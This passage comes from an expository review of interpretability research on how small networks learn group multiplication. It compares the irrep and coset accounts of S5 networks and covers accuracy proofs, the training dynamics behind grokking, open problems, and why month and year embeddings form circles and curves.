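| Replace the neurons' activity with exact entries of ρ(a∘b) | 0.0000007 |

A loss of 4.80 is about what a network would get by giving all 120 answers the same probability. Removing the separate entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the activity made no difference, so the output depended on the 11%.

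The sign irrep cannot solve the task alone, because 60 of the 120 possible answers are even and 60 are odd. It still lowers the loss considerably, probably because the wrong answers that score highest under the standard irrep differ from the right answer by one swap, and so have the opposite sign.

### Different irreps in different training runs

When Chughtai and colleagues repeated the experiment from 50 random starts, the networks varied in which irreps they learned. Most used two, typically the standard and sign irreps, but some used more. The second irrep of size four and the two of size five appeared less often, and the one of size six never appeared.

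The researchers also trained networks on six other groups, including clock addition, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and the shuffles of six objects. All the networks fitted the three-step algorithm, but the irreps again varied between runs. Transformers consistently learned fewer irreps than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters. Two networks can learn the same task with different irreps, so comparing only their Fourier components could suggest that they had learned different tasks.

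The size of an irrep did not reliably predict how often networks learned it. Multiplying the matrices of the standard irrep by −1 for odd shuffles gives the second irrep of size four. Its highest-scoring wrong answers score 1, compared with 2 for the standard irrep, so it separates the right answer from the wrong ones better for the same total size of weights, but the networks learned the standard irrep more often.

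The algorithm as Chughtai and colleagues stated it needs an inverse for every element. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studied transformers trained on multiplication modulo composite numbers, where some elements have no inverse. Modulo 6, no number times 2 gives 1. But 2 and 4 form a small group with 4 as the identity, since 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 4 = 2 and 4 × 4 = 4. The computation in the trained transformers appeared to split into similar parts, and characters and inverses defined within each part explained a substantial fraction of the logits. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) studied an infinite group, for which no network could store a separate table entry for every element.

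### Neurons that respond to cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 128 networks of the same design on S₅. They concluded instead that the networks check which cosets the answer belongs to and do not multiply matrices.

Let H₁ be the subgroup of the 24 shuffles that leave object 1 in place. Combining each of them with a fixed shuffle g gives a coset of 24 shuffles, and the order matters. If a∘b means doing a first and then b, the shuffles in H₁∘g all send object 1 to the same place, while those in g∘H₁ all bring the same object to place 1.

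To find out whether a neuron's table f follows the cosets of a subgroup H, Stander and colleagues compared the variance within the cosets to the total variance:

$$C_H(f)=\frac{\sum_{gH}\mathrm{Var}\big[f|_{gH}\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]}$$

The measure is zero if the table is constant on every coset. For the numbers 0 to 5, the table 1, 4, 7, 1, 4, 7 is constant on the cosets of {0, 3}, so the measure is 0. Each of the two cosets of {0, 2, 4} contains the values 1, 4 and 7 and so has the same variance as the whole table. The formula adds the variances instead of averaging them, so the measure for that subgroup is 2. The subgroup that contains only the identity has to be left out because each of its cosets has just one element, so its variance is zero.

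S₅ has 156 subgroups, few enough to try them all for every neuron. Across the networks trained on S₅ and another 100 trained on the shuffles of six objects, over 99.2% of neurons had a value below 1 for some subgroup, and most of these values were below 0.000001. One neuron had a value of 2.96 for a subgroup with 20 elements after 100,000 training steps, but this fell below 0.00001 by step 130,000.

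A neuron built on H₁ and H₅ shows how cosets can help with the task. Its left table depends only on where a sends object 1, and its right table only on which object b sends to place 5:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left entry if a sends object 1 to place … | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right entry if b sends object … to place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If a sends object 1 to place j, and b sends whatever is in place i to place 5, the two entries add up to 2(i − j). The total is zero exactly when i = j, that is, when a∘b sends object 1 to place 5. For example, if a sends 1 to 3 and b sends 3 to 5, the total is 0 + 0 = 0. If b sends 4 to 5 instead, the total is 0 + 2 = 2, and the neuron turns on.

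An active neuron thus rules out all 24 answers that send 1 to 5, and its output weights lower their logits relative to the others. An inactive neuron is less informative, because ReLU also turns a negative total into zero. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active when that total is negative, so both neurons are inactive only if a∘b sends 1 to 5.

There are 25 such combinations of an object and a place. Every wrong answer sends at least one object to a different place than a∘b does, so at least one combination counts against it, while none counts against the right answer.

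### Objections to matrix multiplication

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well. The character of the standard irrep counts the objects that a∘b and c send to the same place, so a network that counts the cosets a∘b and c share would also produce logits that correlate with that character. The 84.8% therefore does not show which method the network uses.

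Their other objections concern the network's internals. Except for the sign irrep, they found no tables of matrix entries in the weights and no evidence that the neurons multiply matrices. They also pointed out that subgroups and irreps do not match one to one, since S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps. For one type of subgroup with ten elements, the neurons used one of the two irreps of size five in some runs and the second in others, even though the neurons had the same function.

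The output weights also seemed to follow cosets. Neurons that detected the same coset had output weights with an average correlation of 0.81. The average correlation was about zero among neurons whose subgroups were merely of the same type, such as H₁ and H₂, although these neurons often used the same irrep.

Stander and colleagues also tested whether the neurons detect cosets by changing the networks. One change was to replace ReLU with the absolute value. This should help if the neurons detect cosets, because it should then matter only whether a total is zero, not whether it is positive or negative. The change reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They considered this strong evidence of coset detection, because the matrix algorithm gives no reason to expect the improvement.

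Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these changes on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, there are no useful cosets for these networks to detect. The changes nevertheless had similar effects on accuracy:

| Change | Addition modulo 53 | Shuffles of five objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 99.99% |
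| Exchange the left and right tables | 3.85% | 1% |
| Reverse the signs of the left table | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both tables | 99.69% | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 99.88% | 100% |

The results of these tests could have contradicted the coset account, but they are only weak evidence for it because networks that work differently also pass. In both kinds of network, as in the ReLU network for addition modulo 23, the output depends mainly on the ½|x| part of ReLU(x), so replacing ReLU(x) with |x| roughly doubles the useful signal.

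For some commutative groups, such as the pairs (x, y) with each number added modulo a prime p, cosets and irreps describe the same pattern. A wave that depends on kx + ly, where k and l are not both zero, belongs to a single irrep. It is constant on each set of pairs that share a value of kx + ly modulo p, and these sets are the cosets of a subgroup. McCracken and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, found that neurons in networks trained on groups of this kind respond only to cosets.

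### How the two accounts fit together

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together.

In the standard irrep of S₅, the matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For the shuffles of three objects, they permute three vectors that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Wu and colleagues found sets of vectors like these in trained weights. For example, the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron in a network trained on the shuffles of four objects, and to the corners of an icosahedron in one trained on the even shuffles of five.

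Each input table belongs to one corner. The shuffle's matrix moves this corner, and the table's entry for that shuffle is the dot product of the moved corner with a fixed vector v. Shuffles that move the corner to the same place form a coset and have the same entry. The dot product is also a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, so the table uses only one irrep. Wu and colleagues proved that, conversely, any table with both properties has this form.

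Coming from a single irrep and being constant on the cosets of a subgroup are separate properties, and neither is enough by itself. The character of the standard irrep comes from one irrep, but it is not constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element, because it reaches its maximum only at the identity. A table that is constant on cosets can mix several irreps. Stander and colleagues could not explain why the trained neurons each used only one. He and colleagues later proved, for a related design, that training takes each neuron to a single irrep.

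The neuron for H₁ and H₅ fits this description with v = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4). The new finding is that a complete circuit has a neuron, or several that act as one, for every pair of corners, and that they all use the same v. For S₅ this gives 25 neurons, one for each combination of an object p and a place q. Let aₚ be the place where a sends p, and let i be the object that b sends to q. The neuron for p and q has activity ReLU(v at aₚ − v at i), and it lowers the logits of the answers that send p to q.

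Each answer c sends the five objects to five places, so five of the 25 neurons count against it. Apart from a constant, its score is

$$\text{score}(c)=-\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_m-v_{\pi(m)}\big),\qquad \pi=a^{-1}\circ c\circ b^{-1}$$

If c is right, π leaves everything in place and the score is 0. If c is wrong, π moves something, so when the five values are all different, some of the differences vₘ − v_π(m) are not zero. The differences always add up to zero because π only reorders the values, so at least one of them is positive and the wrong answer scores below 0.

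The circuit therefore compares c with a∘b through all the pairs of corners at once, so the ReLU neurons do not have to calculate the entries of ρ(a∘b) one at a time. The resulting score depends only on the matrix of a⁻¹∘c∘b⁻¹, which gives the logits a symmetry that the pizza networks lack. If we replace a with h∘a and c with h∘c, a⁻¹∘c∘b⁻¹ stays the same, and so does the score. The same holds if we replace b with b∘h and c with c∘h.

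The scores are not exactly characters, though. For three objects and v = (1, 0, −1), they compare as follows:

| π | Identity | Swap 1 and 2 | Swap 2 and 3 | Swap 1 and 3 | Each shuffle that moves all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the circuit | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Character | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The character treats all swaps alike, but the circuit does not, because v assigns different values to the three objects. This may be one reason the two characters left about 15% of the logit variance in Chughtai and colleagues' network unexplained.

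### Why some irreps are more common

The sets of corners also help explain why the networks preferred the standard irrep to the other irrep of size four. In the other irrep, odd shuffles reverse the sign of every vector, so the smallest set has ten vectors, the five corners and their opposites. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so this irrep needs 100 neurons, while the standard irrep needs 25.

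| Irrep of S₅ | Smallest set of vectors | Neurons for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, size 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard, size 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First of size 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard times sign, size 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second of size 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Size 6 | 20 | 400 |

According to Wu and colleagues, the size of the smallest set predicts how often the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned each irrep, while the size of the matrices does not. Each network had 128 neurons, too few for a complete circuit with the irrep of size six, and none of the 50 runs learned that irrep. This account explains how often networks learn each irrep across many runs, but not which irreps a particular network will learn.

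### Proofs of accuracy as a test

If an explanation of a network is good, it should make the network's accuracy easier to prove. Wu and colleagues used this idea to compare explanations. Their program receives the trained weights along with an explanation that assigns an irrep and a pair of corners to each neuron. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
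2. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. Because of the symmetry, this lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so one pair is enough.
3. For each pair, it calculates an upper limit on how much the differences between the two networks could reduce this lead.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

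A wrong explanation makes the guarantee weaker but not false, because the program calculates the limit from the real weights. Running the network on every pair gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the weights, so an explanation has to save time as well as give a strong guarantee.

For 100 networks trained on S₅, checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, and the proof took 0.75 seconds, not counting the time to find the explanation. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The average guarantee was 50.4%, since for most networks the guaranteed accuracy was either 0% or nearly 100%.

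Many of the failures occurred because v differed between neurons or some pairs of corners were missing. This was the case in 45% of the networks, and the average guarantee for the others was 91.7%. Networks in which v varied also tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had got stuck at a worse solution.

Wu and colleagues wrote a similar program for the coset account, and it could not guarantee a single correct answer for any network. The account specifies when a neuron's total is zero, but not how large the total is otherwise or the exact output weights, so the program had to assume the worst case for everything left open. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, this is not strong evidence that the account is false. Turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and someone else might make better ones.

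Their own explanation also covers fewer networks trained on other groups. The same two problems occurred in 48% of networks trained on the shuffles of four objects and in 78% of those trained on the even shuffles of five. The researchers do not fully understand how the network gets its answers right when pairs of corners are missing, but they suspect that it approximates the sum over all pairs with fewer neurons.

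All the S₅ networks that Wu and colleagues examined, including those they could not explain, had neurons that used a single irrep and were constant on cosets. These two regularities therefore do not determine how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

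## How training selects the structure and in what order it appears

A network with enough neurons could fit a group's multiplication table without irreps, by using a separate neuron to store the answer for each pair of inputs. Why, then, does training so often lead to irreps, and why do they sometimes take over only long after the network has fitted its training examples?

### The widest margin

An early explanation compares finished networks and ignores the course of training. A network's *margin* is the smallest gap, over all input pairs, between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong answer's logit. Doubling every weight of a squaring network multiplies its logits by eight, so margins are only comparable between weights of the same total size. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so if the penalty on large weights is very weak, the weights that minimize the total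 loss have nearly the largest margin possible for their size.

In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) credits Morwani and colleagues with deriving Fourier features from this principle. Their theorem covers a stylised network that adds modulo p and has at least 4(p − 1) neurons (232 when p = 59).

A single squaring neuron shows why waves do well. Let u and v be its input tables and w its output table, and suppose the entries of w add up to zero. Averaged over all pairs of inputs, the neuron raises the right answer above the average answer by the mean of 2u(a)v(b)w(a + b). If we write the tables as sums of waves with amplitudes Aₖ, Bₖ and Cₖ and phases φₖ, ψₖ and χₖ, this mean is

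$$\frac12\sum_k A_kB_kC_k\cos(\varphi_k+\psi_k-\chi_k)$$

Suppose the squared amplitudes in each table add up to 1. If all three tables use the same single frequency, the product AₖBₖCₖ is 1. If they spread evenly over four frequencies, each amplitude is ½ and the four products add up to only 4 × ⅛ = ½. The cosine is largest when the output phase is the sum of the input phases, which is the rule in Gromov's solution. A neuron therefore gets the largest average lead for its size from one frequency with aligned phases. If enough such neurons cover all the frequencies, the correct answer can have the same lead over every wrong answer for every pair of inputs, so the smallest lead equals the average.

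Training can produce this structure. The Kempner Institute's *Where Do Features Come From?* trained ReLU networks on every sum modulo 71 with a penalty on squared weights. Each neuron's input weights became periodic, with almost all of their Fourier spectrum on one frequency.

The margin argument identifies the best endpoint but doesn't show that gradient training reaches it. The theorem also measures the size of the weights using cubes of the neurons' lengths, whereas standard weight decay uses squares.

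### Following each neuron through training

He and colleagues analysed the training itself. At the start, all the logits in their network are close to zero, so every answer has about the same probability. At this stage, the gradient raises the logit of the right answer relative to the average logit. The loss then becomes a sum of separate scores, one per neuron, so each neuron can be followed on its own. For addition, a neuron's score is the sum above.

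For other groups, the waves become matrix blocks. Let U, V and W be the blocks of Fourier coefficients that a neuron's first input table, second input table and output table have for one irrep. Up to constant factors, U changes according to

$$\frac{dU}{dt}=V^{*}W-sU$$

where V* is the conjugate transpose of V and s is the neuron's current score. The term V*W makes U grow in the direction that matches V and W. The term sU keeps the length of the whole table fixed, and it shrinks all irreps at the same relative rate. V and W follow matching equations.

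He and colleagues prove that, with probability one over the random starting weights, each neuron ends up with a single irrep other than the trivial one. If the irrep has complex entries, its conjugate remains as well, because the weights are real. The surviving blocks have rank one, meaning that each is the product of a column and a row, and they fit together across the layers:

$$W\propto VU,\qquad U\propto V^{*}W,\qquad V\propto WU^{*}$$

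with positive factors. For addition the blocks are single numbers, and the three relations reduce to the rule that the output phase is the sum of the input phases.

In the proof, the score can only rise and has an upper limit, so the weights settle at a point where its gradient is zero. They cannot reach a point with a negative score unless the three tables start with exactly equal amounts of every irrep, which has probability zero. Mixtures and blocks with a rank above one are unstable. For example, a neuron divided equally between two frequencies has 71% of the largest possible score, and strengthening either frequency raises it. The proof shows that random starting weights have zero probability of leading to any of these unstable points.

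The rank-one form also shows how squaring neurons can multiply matrices. For an irrep with real matrices, three vectors p, q and r describe a neuron. Up to scale, its table entries are

$$r^{T}\rho(a)\,q\ \text{ for input } a,\qquad q^{T}\rho(b)\,p\ \text{ for input } b,\qquad r^{T}\rho(c)\,p\ \text{ for answer } c$$

Squaring the sum of the two input entries produces their product, rᵀρ(a)qqᵀρ(b)p. If many neurons share p and r, and their vectors q are spread evenly over all directions, the matrices qqᵀ average to a multiple of the identity. The products then average to a multiple of rᵀρ(a∘b)p, an entry of the product matrix that no single neuron calculates. If p and r are spread evenly too, the logit of c becomes the character of a∘b∘c⁻¹.

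The tables that Wu and colleagues found in ReLU networks also have rank one, with q as the corner that the shuffle moves and r as the fixed vector. But the theorem allows q to be any vector, so it doesn't explain why those tables were constant on cosets.

In an experiment with a group of 21 elements, the 20 neurons shown each concentrated on one irrep and its conjugate, and the blocks approached rank one. The network answered every pair correctly. The theorem itself depends on several assumptions:

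- The network has one hidden layer of squaring neurons, with separate tables for the two inputs.
- Training covers the whole multiplication table, so there are no unseen examples and the theorem cannot explain grokking.
- The weights follow gradient flow without weight decay, from independent starting points spread evenly over a sphere.
- Each table keeps a length of 1, while a small fixed factor scales each neuron's output. A later stage freezes the tables and trains only these factors.
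- The loss is the approximation that holds when the logits are close to zero.

The last assumption leaves a gap because the theorem describes what happens as time goes to infinity. He and colleagues prove only that, for any fixed length of time, the real and approximate weights stay close if the scaling factor is small enough.

### Which irrep a neuron keeps

For commutative groups, He and colleagues also show how the frequencies compete. Suppose the inputs share one table, its amplitude at each frequency equals that of the output table, and the phases are already aligned. The relative growth rate of frequency k is then proportional to

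$$A_k-s$$

If two frequencies start with amplitudes of 0.4 and 0.3, the stronger one grows faster in relative terms, which increases its lead and makes it grow faster still. The frequency with the largest initial amplitude therefore comes to dominate, and the others shrink exponentially. This result requires a group with an odd number of elements, so it doesn't cover the twelve-hour clock, where frequency 6 is its own conjugate. A separate proof shows that the phases become aligned, but it assumes that the neuron starts with only one frequency. When both processes happen at once, a strong frequency with badly aligned phases may not dominate. In an earlier paper on modular addition, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) called this kind of selection a lottery ticket because the random starting weights determine the outcome.

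Larger irreps start training with an advantage. A random table for the 24 shuffles of four objects has on average 9/24 of its squared length in each irrep of size three, but only 1/24 in the sign irrep, which has size one. Larger irreps were more common in the experiments of He and colleagues, even though a neuron with a smaller irrep could reach a higher score, so the initial advantage seems to matter more than the final score.

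This does not hold for the networks of Chughtai and colleagues, which never learned the six-dimensional irrep even though it has the largest initial share, 36/120. Those networks were narrow, used ReLU and were trained with weight decay on part of the table, and any of these differences could explain the result.

ReLU alone can prevent a neuron from settling on one irrep. Memana considers one ReLU neuron trained without weight decay on addition modulo a prime p of at least 5. Suppose the neuron is active only when both inputs are 0, and its output weight for the right answer, 0, is lower than its output weights for the other answers. Its activity then makes the right answer less likely, so training lowers the two input weights until the neuron turns off. It then receives no gradient, so its weights stop changing. Each table is left with one value at 0 and another everywhere else, a spike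 that contains all frequencies equally. For p = 5, each of the two frequencies has half of the total.

The same happens from all starting weights close enough to these, so it has a positive probability, which Memana does not estimate. From other starting weights, the neuron stays active forever for just one pair of inputs and memorises its answer. A squaring neuron has no range of inputs where it is inactive, so these examples do not contradict the theorem of He and colleagues. They show that the theorem would not hold for ReLU without further conditions. Whether it holds for smooth functions that are positive everywhere, such as softplus, is an open question.

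### Longer sequences and learning in steps

The way a network's inputs encode the group elements can also give some irreps an advantage. As He and colleagues describe it, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) studied networks that combine a sequence of group elements instead of two, and represented each element by the vector it produces when it acts on one fixed starting vector. A one-hot label contains every irrep in a proportion that depends only on the irrep's size, but a different starting vector can contain more of some irreps and less of others.

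Marchetti et al. focused on how the network acquires irreps step by step. Their method, Alternating Gradient Flow, describes training as alternating between selecting features and growing them. He et al. instead used ordinary gradient flow to study where each neuron ends up.

Levine describes a simpler system, first solved by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, in which one can calculate such steps exactly. A network with two layers and no nonlinearity learns a linear map, which splits into independent patterns of different strengths. For suitable starting weights, the learned amount a of a pattern with strength s follows

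$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a)$$

where τ sets the time scale. With τ = 1 and a starting value of 0.001, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.5, and half of a pattern of strength 0.5 at time 6.2. Each pattern stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly, so the training loss falls in steps. In grokking, the training loss is already low when the sudden change comes, so it needs a different explanation.

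### Three proposed stages

Hwang and Park divide grokking into three stages. During *memorisation*, the network fits its training examples. During *symmetry acquisition*, its predictions for related inputs come to agree, and it becomes accurate on unseen examples. During *geometric organisation*, the embedding contracts to a few dimensions and takes on a regular shape such as a circle.

They measure agreement with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of predicted probabilities, P and Q:

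$$D(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

Suppose a network adding 3 and 5 gives 8 a probability of 90% and 9 a probability of 10%, but gives each of them 50% when the inputs are swapped. The KL divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.37 nats, the divergence in the other direction is 0.51, and their average is 0.44.

For addition, Hwang and Park check both commutativity and associativity. They also train networks to predict the distance between two points on a graph. If y lies on a shortest path from x to z, the distances from x to y and from y to z should add up to the distance from x to z. Their measure combines the predicted probabilities for the two shorter distances and compares the result with the direct prediction for the whole distance. In a third kind of task, the network compares people by attributes such as age or height,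 so if a ranks below b and b below c, a should rank below c.

Hwang and Park trained 20 networks on each task and plotted the measure of violation at various points in training. The networks were consistently accurate on unseen examples only when violation was below a certain level. They call this a soft threshold and show it only in plots, without a number.

The threshold does not establish that low violation causes generalisation. A network that gives the right answer to every sum with high probability will automatically treat (3, 5) and (5, 3) alike, so low violation could instead be a result of generalisation. Hwang and Park present the measure as a way to predict success, but according to the paper's appendix, the colours in the plots show whether a network had already generalised when it was measured. If so, the threshold does not show that the measure gives advance warning.

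Low violation is also not enough for correct answers, since a network that always gives the same probabilities, whatever the inputs, is perfectly commutative but wrong about most sums. The symmetry has to be combined with the training examples. In the main experiment on addition, the training data contained 30% of the pairs. Perfect commutativity would extend the correct answers to every pair whose swapped version was in the training data, bringing the total to 1 − 0.7² = 51% of pairs. The network needs other regularities to answer the rest correctly.

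Hwang and Park then added a penalty for violations to the training loss. Networks with this penalty needed fewer steps to become fully accurate on unseen examples, and in a setting without weight decay the time fell by up to a factor of 100. Penalties that encourage low-dimensional or smooth embeddings helped less. These experiments show that pushing a network towards the right symmetries speeds up learning. They don't show that ordinary training works this way, because the penalty supplies information about the task that the network would otherwise have to learn from examples.

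### Are these rules symmetries?

Associativity gives rise to task symmetries, because it ensures that replacing a with h∘a changes the answer by h. The rule about distances doesn't imply a symmetry, since it holds in every connected graph, including irregular graphs that change under every rearrangement of their points. Likewise, "older than" is transitive among people of different ages, even though every rearrangement of them changes who is older than whom. Hwang and Park use "symmetry" for any consistency rule that connects several answers. Their results on graphs and comparisons may therefore be informative about generalisation, but the lines and grids in those embeddings are not necessarily imprints of a symmetry.

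They also offer a proof that commutativity and associativity lead to a circle. The proof starts by placing the numbers on an interval from 0 to p and joining its ends, which already makes a circle. The general version assumes that the numbers lie in a one-dimensional compact commutative group and uses the fact that the only connected group of this kind is a circle. The proof therefore shows how a circle can appear in a space of many dimensions, where it may wind around at several frequencies at once, but not why a network would use one.

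The two rules alone do not require a circle. The equal-angle arrangement that Tan and colleagues compared with the circle treats all numbers alike and is compatible with both rules, but it needs far more dimensions. Something else must favour few dimensions, and Hwang and Park attribute this to weight decay and similar effects, which in their account take over during the last stage.

### Weight decay and the length of the delay

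Weight decay has a larger role in some explanations. Nanda and colleagues distinguished three phases: memorisation, the formation of the Fourier circuit, and a clean-up in which the memorised part disappears. In this account, as Hwang and Park summarise it, weight decay drives the formation of the circuit because it favours solutions with small weights.

Hwang and Park tested whether weight decay is necessary by training a two-layer network on addition without it. The network became fully accurate on unseen sums, but it trained on 80% of the pairs, while the transformer in the main experiment trained on 30%. With 80% of the pairs, commutativity alone would give the correct answers for 96% of the table. The result shows that a network can learn addition without weight decay, as Gromov had already found, but it doesn't show whether weight decay matters when examples are scarce.

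In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) studied the delay more directly by training 20 networks on 40% of the table for the shuffles of five objects. Before training, they worked out which parts of the embedding could support a full solution. If a part must respect the task's symmetries on both sides, it must consist of complete irreps, and these irreps must distinguish all the shuffles. The smallest candidates are the two irreps of size four, each taking up 16 of the 120 dimensions.

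All the networks fitted their training examples within 390 steps, but the median network needed 64,050 steps to reach 95% accuracy on unseen pairs. For much of this delay, the sign irrep produced almost all of the group-structured part of the logits (96% at step 10,000). This irrep alone cannot raise accuracy above 1/60. Late in the delay, a four-dimensional irrep overtook it. The memorised part of the logits then fell to zero, and accuracy on unseen pairs completed its jump.

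When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to one of the candidates from the start, the median delay fell from 64,050 steps to 150. Moving the initial embeddings towards a random set of 16 dimensions did not shorten the delay. They also paused ordinary runs, rotated the embeddings towards the candidate and resumed training. This shortened the delay by a factor of 2.2 when done at step 5,000 and by a factor of 1.4 at step 30,000. So the position of the embeddings affects how long the delay lasts and is not just a sign of progress.

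Weight decay changed how quickly networks generalised but was not essential, since a network confined to the right dimensions generalised without it. Across experiments that varied weight decay and gradient noise, the delay between memorising and generalising ranged from 45,700 to 137,600 steps, and weight decay caused most of that variation. The delay also depends on the optimiser, and it almost disappeared with small random batches.

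Hwang and Park's last two stages are not clearly separated in these measurements. A random embedding has 13.3% of its squared length in the right 16 dimensions. In the networks of Jeong and colleagues, the median was 54.5% when they reached 95% accuracy and 90.5% at the end of training. Part of the geometric structure was in place by the time the networks generalised, and more formed afterwards. Eight of the 20 networks never exceeded 58% but still generalised fully.

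### What theory cannot yet predict

Before training, Jeong and colleagues could narrow the outcome down to two irreps but could not predict which would win. The standard irrep, for which others had already found coset circuits in trained networks, won in all 20 runs, even when the other had a larger share at the start. Jeong and colleagues do not know why, but Wu and colleagues' explanation would fit, since a complete circuit needs far fewer neurons for the standard irrep than for the other irrep of size four. When Jeong and colleagues raised the other irrep's share of the initial embedding to 18%, however, that irrep won in all ten runs.

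In September 2026, Levine included this question in a list of open problems for mathematicians, as MAIS-05 (short for "Math for AI Safety"). The problem concerns any finite group and a network with one hidden layer of a given width. The starting weights are normally distributed, and training follows gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss with weight decay. The trained network uses a random subset of the group's irreps, and the problem is to find the probability of each subset and how it depends on the width and the strength of the weight decay.

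He and colleagues answer a simpler version of the question, for commutative groups with an odd number of elements. In their approximation, neurons do not affect one another, and each is equally likely to learn any frequency. For a group of 15 elements, which has seven frequencies, the probability that none of 20 neurons learns a particular frequency is (6/7)²⁰, or about 4.6%. Wide networks should therefore use every frequency. This agrees with the earlier finding for networks without a trainable embedding, but not with the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which used five of 56 frequencies. With a shared embedding and weight decay, the frequencies that neurons learn are no longer independent.

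MAIS-06 asks whether the simplest solutions must consist of single-frequency neurons. It measures a solution's simplicity by the *local learning coefficient* λ. The volume of nearby weights with a loss below a small ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so a smaller λ means that more of the nearby weights fit almost as well. For example, suppose two weights a and b each range from −1 to 1. If the loss is a² + b², then λ = 1, and only 0.008% of the square has a loss below 0.0001. If the loss is a²b², every point with a = 0 or b = 0 fits perfectly. Then λ = ½, and 5.6% of the square has a loss below 0.0001.

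Levine considers squaring neurons that learn addition modulo an odd number p with squared-error loss. At least one exact solution consists of single-frequency neurons. The problem is to prove or refute that every exact fit with the smallest λ in a region around such a solution also consists of single-frequency neurons, apart from neurons that contribute nothing. The smallest interesting case is p = 5 with nine neurons.

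Neither problem appears to have a published solution as of early December 2026. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (2026) derives exact formulas for λ in squaring networks trained on modular arithmetic, and reports that λ tracks the emergence of generalisation during training. Even a proof for MAIS-06 would not settle what training does, because the theory behind λ concerns Bayesian learning, which gives every possible set of weights a probability based on how well it fits the data. Whether gradient descent prefers the same solutions is also an open problem on Levine's list.

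## Symmetries of ordinary text and images

Text and photographs have only approximate symmetries, unlike multiplication tables, whose symmetries are exact. January and February appear together in text about as often as June and July do, after adjusting for how common each word is. In a large collection of photographs, an edge is about as likely to appear in one place as in another. These symmetries in the training data can leave imprints on a network even if it never has to add months or shift a picture.

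### Why months lie on a circle

In language models, the internal activity for the twelve months often forms a circle in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this circle to how often months appear near one another in text. Its theory concerns word embeddings, which are simpler than language models because each word has one vector and training uses only counts of which words appear close together.

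Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words i and j together in a short stretch of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ the probabilities of the separate words. Karkada and colleagues compare the pair with what chance would produce:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

The matrix entry for two words is 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, 0.67 if they appear together twice as often as chance predicts, and −2 if they never do. Methods such as word2vec learn word vectors whose dot products approximate these entries. Vectors with fewer dimensions than there are words can capture only the strongest patterns in the matrix, which are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each coordinate of the word vectors, taken across all words, is then given by one of these eigenvectors, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

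Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, with December and January as neighbours. The 12×12 block for the months is then *circulant*, like the matrix for the dial with four positions, so its eigenvectors are waves. A cosine and a sine of the same frequency have equal eigenvalues, so together they place the months on a circle.

How large each circle is depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls off with time. In Wikipedia, an exponential decay fits well. If the year runs from −1 to 1 and σ is the time over which the entry falls by a factor of e, the wave with n cycles per year has the amplitude

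$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}},\qquad k_n=\pi n$$

up to a common scale. For σ = 1, which is half a year, this gives 0.43 for n = 1, 0.22 for n = 2 and 0.15 for n = 3. The formula is exact only in the limit of many evenly spaced words, but twelve are nearly enough: the true ratio of the second amplitude to the first is 0.54 instead of 0.52. The circle with one cycle per year then accounts for about 61% of the variance among the months, and the waves with two cycles for about 17%. These faster waves bend the circle into a saddle shape.

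Networks trained on text place the months around the circle in calendar order, which modular addition does not require. A network that adds modulo 12 can use frequency 5, which would put January next to June and August. Training on text favours frequency 1, the slowest wave, because months close in time appear together most often.

### Why years form an open curve

The co-occurrence of two years also depends mainly on the time between them, but the sequence of years has two ends. December and January often appear together, while 1700 and 2020 rarely do. The co-occurrence matrix for years still has equal entries along each diagonal, but its rows do not wrap around.

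The eigenvectors are still waves, but they must fit the two ends, so their frequencies are no longer whole numbers. For σ = 1, the slowest wave completes about 0.65 of a cycle between the first year and the last, and the next completes about 1.05. The slowest coordinate therefore mostly rises from past to present, while the next is low at both ends and high in the middle. Plotted against each other, they trace an open horseshoe. Faster waves with smaller amplitudes add ripples to it.

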